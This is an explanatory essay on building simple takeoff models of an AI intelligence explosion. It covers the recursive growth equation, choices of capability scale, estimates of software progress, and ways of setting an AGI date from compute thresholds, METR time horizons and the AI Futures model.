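# Building a simple simulation of an AI intelligence explosion: AGI date, recursive improvement, takeoff speed and hardware growth

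## What a takeoff model is

A takeoff model is a small set of equations for calculating how fast AI would improve once AI systems do AI research. Takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task in AI research as well as human experts, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Other writers define both terms differently. The modeler states some assumptions, such as how much faster research goes when AI does it, and calculates how, under those assumptions, AI would improve over time.

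The curve is hard to guess because of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI sooner. This loop already operates to some extent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

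Loops like this are common in technology. For instance, better chips run better chip-design software, yet the chip industry has needed more and more engineers to keep up its pace. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work the product could take over. An AI system that does research could replace engineers on a growing share of tasks, rather than just helping them as a design tool does.

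### Good's argument and Solomonoff's arithmetic

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

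Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added numbers to this argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells his example in its simplest form. Human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AI researchers as good as those engineers take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling also takes two years. But they now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, approaches four years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

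The tenth doubling brings the total gain to about a thousandfold and finishes a day and a half before the four years are up. The twenty-first doubling takes one minute, in which the AI researchers have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and start running on it.

The original calculation, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which then halved about every four years. It assumed that society spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. These join the human computer-science community, and the bigger the community, the faster the price falls. If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget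 a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price soon matters more than the budget.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead expected the research community to become a hundred times larger within the 11 years. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that known physics rules out endless improvement, though he also thought it unlikely that human brains are near the physical limits. A more practical obstacle is the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. Someone still has to train the next model or build the next chip, and the time needed for that will not shrink to zero.

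The example is still useful. Exponential growth describes rabbits on a new island very well until the grass runs out, and Ord similarly argues that the explosive curve may fit progress across many factors of ten before it fails. The example also makes it easy to see two assumptions, that AI does all of the research and that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The history of chips is evidence against the second.

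Suppose each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes two years. If the work triples each time instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years. Progress slows even though AI is still doing all the research and improving itself.

### The growth equation

A single equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^m

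Here A is the level of AI capability, on whatever scale the modeller has chosen, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent m sets how strongly current capability feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(m−1). When A doubles, that rate changes by a factor of 2^(m−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the last.

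The table sets the first doubling at two years in every row and shows the rest, in years.

| m | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five (32-fold gain) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 22.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.9 | 4 |

The bottom row is the two-year version of Solomonoff's example. With m above 1, progress keeps speeding up even without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. With m at exactly 1, growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge because the slightest change in m makes growth faster or slower than exponential. The paper describes the case below 1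 as "fizzling out", which can mislead. At m = 0.5, for example, the percentage growth rate dwindles, but capability grows with the square of time and has no ceiling.

Good's premise requires only that each machine help build a better one. That happens in every row of the table, but progress accelerates in only two, so an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop.

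It is also easy to confuse k with m. Doubling k halves all the times in the table but doesn't change the pattern along each row. Burtsev (2026) builds much of his analysis in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* on this difference. More computing power or more staff can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying, so a steep benchmark curve is poor evidence that m exceeds 1. A large k can still cause harm. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

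Two opposing forces determine m. More or better AI researchers speed up research, while each further improvement is harder to find. (Ord calls this exponent r, but most other models use r for the returns to research, a different quantity that also has its threshold at 1.) Chan and colleagues put historical estimates of both forces into the equation, which implies an m of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings never stop, software quality becomes infinite less than two months later, at about 19 months, so the result depends heavily on where the modeller stops the curve.

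This also explains why the term "intelligence explosion" is confusing. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months or less. The second meaning is more useful for a modeller because it could happen.

Holding m constant is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to weaken if human labour, data or computing power becomes scarce, in which case a real acceleration could be short-lived. A power of A is also only one possible form for the equation. In Ord's alternative, dA/dt is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their lengths never add up to a finite total, so A outgrows every exponential without becoming infinite at any date.

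### When, how long and how far

Two people who disagree about "fast AI progress" may be talking about different things. One may mean the date of AGI, and the other the time from AGI to superintelligence. The question of how far AI can improve before it reaches a limit underlies both.

The growth equation measures time from the point when AI takes over the research, so the modeller has to estimate that date from other evidence. Burtsev explicitly places AGI and superintelligence on his capability scale by hand, at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to the limit of the current research paradigm, and studies only the transition between them. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) bases its date for automated coding mainly on extrapolating the length of software task that AI can complete, while its takeoff forecast depends largely on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning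 from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, does not trust its dates very much and trusts its takeoff forecasts less.

Chalmers had already split the older argument in this way. He gave one time span for the arrival of human-level AI ("before long", meaning within centuries) and another for the steps beyond it ("soon after", meaning within decades). A reader can accept either and reject the other. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can consistently expect superintelligence in 2061.

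In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill analyse how far progress goes separately from whether it accelerates. The table shows why. Suppose superintelligence lies five doublings past AGI. With m = 2 and a ceiling at four times the starting level, progress accelerates but stops after two doublings, which take three years, and never reaches superintelligence. With m = 1 and no ceiling in the way, progress continues at a steady pace and gets there after ten years.

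The three are not fully independent. If AGI arrives later, more computing power will probably be available, which may shorten the takeoff.

### The published models

Most of the models in current use date from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all of them elaborate the equation above.

- In the Full Takeoff Model (2023), Tom Davidson divides software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over step by step as computing power and software efficiency grow.
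- The research group Epoch AI follows a similar scheme in GATE, starting from the computing power that training an AGI might require.
- Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether software progress alone could keep accelerating after full automation.
- Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate how quick and how large such a software explosion would be.
- AI Futures joins a forecast of automated coding to a takeoff in a single model.
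- Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) add the loops that run through hardware and the wider economy.
- Cunningham and colleagues draw the loops as a network and conclude, from a rough calibration, that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.
- Ord studies what happens when each trip round the loop takes a definite time.
- Burtsev adds the exchange of improvements between laboratories, which can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single laboratory is.
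- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates what AI can do from how cheaply it does it, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of random draws.

### What a model can and cannot supply

The simplest use of a model is to work out what a set of beliefs implies, including whether the beliefs conflict. For example, someone might believe that the first doubling after AGI will take two years, that superintelligence is at least one doubling beyond AGI, and that takeoff will finish within a year because the feedback is so strong. These beliefs conflict for any value of the exponent m, because raising m shortens the later doublings but not the first. At least one of them must be wrong. Chalmers valued formal argument for a similar reason, because it shows opponents exactly what they must deny and lets them weigh the consequences.

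AI Futures gives a more modest reason for building models, which is that they make explicit a judgement that would otherwise stay in the forecaster's head. A reader who disagrees with one of the guesses can change it and run the model again.

The guesses that go into a takeoff model have to come from outside it. AI Futures says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive. Its December 2025 update moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of that shift came from changes in how the model represents AI's help with research, and less came from new evidence about the world. Such a large shift from changes to the model is a good reason to be suspicious of any single date.

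Burtsev calls his scenarios conditional demonstrations and declines to assign them probabilities. Tadepalli reports a probability of 49 per cent, which is the share of draws that meet the condition for acceleration, given the ranges he chose for the inputs. Different ranges would change that figure, and existing estimates of his most important input, the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, differ by a factor of ten.

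## Deciding what the model measures, takes in and gives out

In the growth equation, A stands for "the level of AI capability", and a modeller has to define this as something measurable before choosing any other number. The usual candidates are software efficiency, effective compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. All four rise as AI improves, but in different ways, so a value of m that fits one can be badly wrong for another.

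### Four candidates for A

Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a fixed amount of computing yields, relative to today. Researchers usually estimate it from the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the computing, S has tripled. Growth in S is commonly called "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks this is probably a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

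S suits the growth equation well because it has a true zero and affects research directly. If AI researchers need half as much computing to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But this effect depends on the computing needed to run AI, while most estimates of S concern the computing needed to train it. Chan and colleagues assume that better training efficiency raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. They also cite estimates that the price of running a model of given ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability, partly because of better hardware.

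S does not measure the AI's intelligence. Ord notes that a model built on it describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

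Effective compute (S × C) combines software efficiency with hardware. If methods become ten times as efficient, a training run of 10^25 operations does what used to take 10^26. This makes effective compute a natural scale for thresholds such as "superintelligence is 12 doublings past AGI". It can mislead when S includes gains from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computing. Distillation like this greatly reduces the computing needed to match an existing model, but it does not help anyone surpass that model. Multiplying S by C also assumes that a software improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) contradict this assumption.

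The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from test results. Any single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) soon stops being informative, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

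where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The fitting program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores at once.

This procedure does not fix the scale's zero or unit. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper, but Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 15 per cent on the current scale and at least 35 per cent on the original one. The growth equation uses percentage increases, so raw ECI scores should never go into it.

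The index also leaves out speed and price, and it averages over different skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* showed GPT-6 Astra leading the overall index with 166 but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The software engineering scores may be more relevant to a model of AI research. Setting AGI at a particular ECI score is harder still. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so it is doubtful whether people and AI belong on one axis.

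The fourth candidate is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. People use its trend to forecast AGI, and hours are easier to picture than index points. But the tasks are mostly well-defined software and computer-security jobs. Ord lists continual learning, creativity and learning from few examples among the skills they do not test.

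Measuring capability in hours also gives strange results. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that change was a bigger advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what most people mean by capability.

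### How the scale shapes the curve

The trends Ho and colleagues found in models up to late 2025 show how much the choice matters. Their figures imply the following changes in a typical year.

| Measure | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency | about 6 times |
| Effective compute | about 26 times |
| Capability index (original scale) | plus 0.55 |
| Time horizon | about 7.6 times |

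If every year looks like this, the same underlying progress gives exponential growth in three of the measures (m = 1 in the growth equation) and linear growth in the index (m = 0).

Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs rise by similar amounts each year, so people often say the programs improve only linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the strength scale. Ord sees no obvious reason to call either scale the right one.

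In a takeoff model, m therefore applies only to a particular scale. Suppose A follows the growth equation with m = 2, and let B be its natural logarithm. Then dB/dt = ke^B, which is not a power of B. The value of 1.39 derived from Chan and colleagues' figures is based on estimates of efficiency, so it cannot simply be reused in a model that uses ECI.

A modeller can avoid the problem by converting the whole loop at once. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. On that scale, a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The 6.5 figure depends on the scale, but the scale cancels out when they multiply the figure by how much research effort rises with capability.

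Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. Ord shows that the condition for reaching infinity is the same for A and its logarithm, because if A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. However, A can grow faster than exponentially even when its logarithm does not.

A measure of AI progress can rise to infinity even when the AI improves at a steady rate. If an AI makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its steps, and that rate falls by one percentage point a month, the average number of steps between mistakes is 10 at first, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This is the m = 2 curve of Solomonoff's explosion, yet reliability has only climbed steadily from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord makes this argument using mean time between failures, a measure from engineering, and uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes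 from the choice of scale. He thinks the time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, and other AI systems could still be far more capable.

Conversely, effective compute could grow without limit while the AI stayed poor at work whose quality can't be checked automatically, because much recent training relies on automatic checking.

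Apparent acceleration needs similar care. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' index scores rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, and METR's time horizon sped up at about the same time. The y-axis essay suggests that both measures might show acceleration even if progress were steady, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and METR's test joins an easier set of tasks to a harder set. The essay calls the evidence far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues' method for spotting accelerations also detected one in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. I would be wary of any m fitted to this apparent acceleration.

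In a simple model, software efficiency is the best quantity to feed back into research, and effective compute is the best one for setting thresholds. ECI and the time horizon are more useful for checking the results against real AI systems than as variables in the equation.

### One slider too many

The next decision is which numbers the user sets and which the model calculates. A small interactive model does not work with four sliders for the AGI date, the rate of software improvement, the rate of hardware growth and the length of takeoff, though this is an obvious design.

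Suppose that after AGI software efficiency doubles s times a year and compute doubles h times a year, and that superintelligence lies 12 doublings of effective compute past AGI. Doublings add, so

takeoff duration = 12 / (s + h)

With AGI in 2030, s = 5 and h = 1, takeoff lasts two years and ends in 2032. If the user then sets the duration slider to one year, the curve still crosses the superintelligence threshold in 2032, but the slider implies 2031. The program must either ignore a slider or show two dates for the same event. The model is over-specified because the user can set more quantities than the equations leave free.

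In this toy model, the AGI date only shifts the curve along the calendar, so the conflict is among the other three sliders. But if the modeller defines AGI as a level of effective compute, the date can't be set independently either. For example, if AGI is ten doublings above today's level and effective compute doubles four times a year, AGI is two and a half years away.

There are two consistent designs.

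| Design | AGI date | Software doublings a year | Hardware doublings a year | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration as output | 2030 (set) | 5 (set) | 1 (set) | 2 years (calculated) |
| Duration as target | 2030 (set) | 11 (calculated) | 1 (set) | 1 year (set) |

The program can calculate takeoff duration from the user's assumptions, or it can take a target duration and solve for the rate of software progress required, s = 12/duration − h. For a one-year takeoff, software efficiency would have to double roughly every five weeks, which the user can compare with evidence. The program should reject a 15-year target, which gives s = −0.2, because hardware alone would reach the threshold in 12 years and software would have to get worse to delay it.

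Once progress accelerates, "improvement rate" could mean the initial pace or the strength of the feedback (m). The modeller has to say which one the program solves for, because two takeoffs of the same length can end at different speeds. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings take 17 months. Shortening the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 3.2 cuts the total to 12 months, and so does leaving the first doubling alone and raising m from 1.39 to about 1.66. The ninth doubling takes 11 days in the first case and three or four in the second.

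The same problem arises in smaller parts of a model. Ord defines the doubling time as the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. If a new generation takes six months and is four times as good (two doublings), the doubling time is three months. If a model has separate inputs for all three quantities, someone will eventually enter values that are inconsistent.

### The starting rate of software progress

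Estimates of the current pace of software progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Anson Ho and others (2024) estimate a gain of 3 times a year for pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5 to 2.5 times, depending on scale. For the whole training process, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year and Anson Ho (2026) estimates 10 times.

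Researchers also use other starting values. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months comes from Ho and colleagues' central estimate of growth of about 6× a year. A doubling time of three months means growth of 16× a year, which was also Scher's (2025) median estimate, according to Epoch AI. The highest figure here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

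A yearly growth factor can be converted to a doubling time for comparison. The base-2 logarithm of the factor gives doublings a year, and dividing 12 by that number gives months per doubling.

| Estimate | Times a year | Doublings a year | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 | 0.6 | 20.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | 2.5 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
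| 2024 paper, pre-training | 3 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Anson Ho's 2026 guess | 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Three-month doubling | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | 5.9 | 2 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Pre-training figures miss most of the gains from post-training, the later phase that produced reasoning models. The labels are also imprecise. Epoch AI lists the Whitfill study as 3 times a year and "mostly pre-training" because so little public data exists on post-training compute. MIRI's figure measures the falling cost of matching a level that an earlier model had already reached. That helps predict how soon competitors will catch up, but a takeoff model needs the pace at the frontier.

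The estimated rate of software progress also depends on the method. Ho and colleagues assume that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b is software quality. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe, then measure how fast b rises among the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising 0.297 a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is sensitive to k, which is in the exponent and comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Used separately, the three families imply factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year.

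Anson Ho gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year around the guess of 10, and admits that his numbers might change from day to day. A tenfold yearly gain would make the software of DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look that different. Better data may account for much of this, but Ho is not convinced that it can explain so large a gain.

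In a simple model, I would set the first doubling time to 4.5 months and also run it with 7.6 and 3 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, every later doubling time scales with the first, so their 17-month result becomes about 29 months with the slower start and 11 with the faster one. All these estimates describe research that people still largely direct. A model that begins at AGI needs the pace of progress on that date, which could already be faster.

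The starting pace also affects the estimate of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to triple each year, which gives a return of 1. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year over the same period, with research effort still tripling, the return would be about 2.1. Someone who raises the starting pace to 10 times a year but keeps a return based on 3 is therefore assuming two incompatible histories of software efficiency.

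## Setting the AGI date

A takeoff model can get its AGI date in three ways. The user can type in a year, the program can calculate when effective compute will cross a threshold, or it can draw a date from a probability distribution.

### Typing in a year

The AGI year a user enters often matters less than they expect. In the earlier toy model with a two-year takeoff, moving AGI from 2030 to 2035 shifts the whole curve five years later without changing its shape.

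The AGI date affects the takeoff only if something else in the model, most obviously compute, depends on it. If hardware doubles every year, an AGI that arrives in 2035 has 32 times as much compute as one that arrives in 2030, and can run 32 times as many copies. With a parallel-work exponent (λ) of 0.5, research then starts about 5.7 (√32) times as fast. The human workforce can matter in a similar way, because AI adds less to a large research staff than to a small one.

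However, a later AGI date leaves less room for software to improve during the takeoff. Suppose software efficiency can double only 20 more times, and 2.6 of those doublings happen each year before AGI. About ten doublings are left for the takeoff if AGI is four years away, but fewer than two if it is seven years away.

It is unclear whether takeoff would be faster after an early AGI or a late one. In AI Futures' December 2025 model, an early AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same parameters speed up both AGI's arrival and the takeoff. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, and suspects that a late AGI would take off extremely fast because so much compute would have built up by then.

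### Calculating the date from a threshold

The second method needs a gap between today's effective compute and the level that AGI requires. If the gap and both growth rates are in orders of magnitude, then

years to AGI = gap / (software growth + hardware growth)

If the gap to AGI is 3 orders of magnitude, and software and hardware each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, AGI is three years away. If hardware growth halves, the total falls to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year and the wait rises to four years. Slower hardware growth would probably slow software progress too, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. If software growth also fell to 0.4, the wait would be 4.6 years.

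The gap is the hardest number to justify, and doubling it doubles the wait. Early forecasters based it on the human brain. According to AI Futures, Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second, and in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing needed to train something like a brain, and reached a median of 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used the same approach and gave 2040 with his original settings, but newer data on compute and software move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

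AI Futures thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but it now prefers to estimate the threshold from benchmark trends, especially METR's time horizon.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If AGI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon has to grow 74-fold, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take about 22 months and end in autumn 2028. At METR's older estimate of seven months each, they would take about 43 months and end in mid-2030.

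The choice of target horizon matters at least as much as the doubling time. Kokotajlo has wondered whether AGI would need a horizon of only one month or as long as 100 years. He meant tasks completed with 80 per cent reliability, a stricter standard than the 50 per cent used for the 27-hour figure.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
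|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 | 90 |

Errors in the starting point matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that moves the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

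A well-measured doubling time can still change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It argues that companies can't keep expanding this training so fast once it takes up a large share of their computing.

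Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may be too steep for later progress.

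The horizon target also converts to an effective-compute threshold. By Ho and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows about 26-fold in a typical year and the horizon grows 7.6-fold. A 74-fold rise in the horizon then corresponds to an increase of about 3 orders of magnitude in effective compute, the same gap as in the threshold example. Growth of 26-fold a year closes that gap in 2.1 years.

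### Why a long horizon is not AGI

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, but much of AI research is hard to check. For example, nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice.

METR's update included some hard-to-score tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR's researchers scored new evaluations designed by AI models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the lag may not be permanent.

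Even ordinary work inside AI companies seems to be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail those on the benchmark by about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

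A 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore better evidence that AI can automate coding than that it has reached AGI. A modeller who uses this horizon as the AGI threshold should add a delay for the parts of research other than coding, or model those parts separately.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures, whose full name is the AI Futures Project, model it separately. They mostly avoid the word AGI and track five milestones:

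- An Automated Coder can replace an AI project's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's research taste, so it can automate AI software research completely. This is the closest match to AGI as defined here.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two.
- A Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
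- Artificial superintelligence is above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the December 2025 version, the user first guesses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The program then extrapolates the relationship between horizon and effective compute to find how much effective compute that horizon requires. By default, each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. This default is based on the argument that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually steepen sharply.

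The program then simulates the growth of effective compute from the project's computing power, its human staff and the help it gets from AI. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute crosses the threshold. The model can give a different date from a straight-line extrapolation of METR's chart because a shortage of chips delays the crossing and AI that speeds up research brings it forward.

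After that, coding is no longer the main constraint. The project can write code for experiments very quickly but has limited compute to run them, so it gains most from choosing better experiments. In the model, this skill, called research taste, improves as effective compute grows. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's research taste matches the best human's, and how long this takes depends partly on how good its taste was when coding was automated.

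In the last stage AI does all the research. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but further improvements become harder to find. With the median settings the growing difficulty has the stronger effect, so if only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter instead. Growing compute speeds up the takeoff in both cases. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. Lifland, who helped build the model, raised these estimates to 30 and 60 per cent, largely because it leaves out automated hardware research and production.

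The predicted dates are sensitive to modeling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one assumption about horizon growth can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Why the date moved back, then forward

The group's earlier model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, used a slightly stronger milestone called the superhuman coder. With median settings and accelerating horizons it gave January 2027, and the December 2025 model gave December 2031. AI Futures divide the five-year difference roughly as follows:

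| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing and human staff | 1 year |
| Computing for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |

The biggest change corrected the old model's implicit assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI systems between the current ones and the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. The delay is about 3.25 years compared with the old model's version with steady exponential horizon growth.

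The forecasts soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one. If the horizon steadily doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added AI company revenue and coding uplift as two other ways to set the threshold. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI, so an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The group extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the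 Automated Coder in May 2028.

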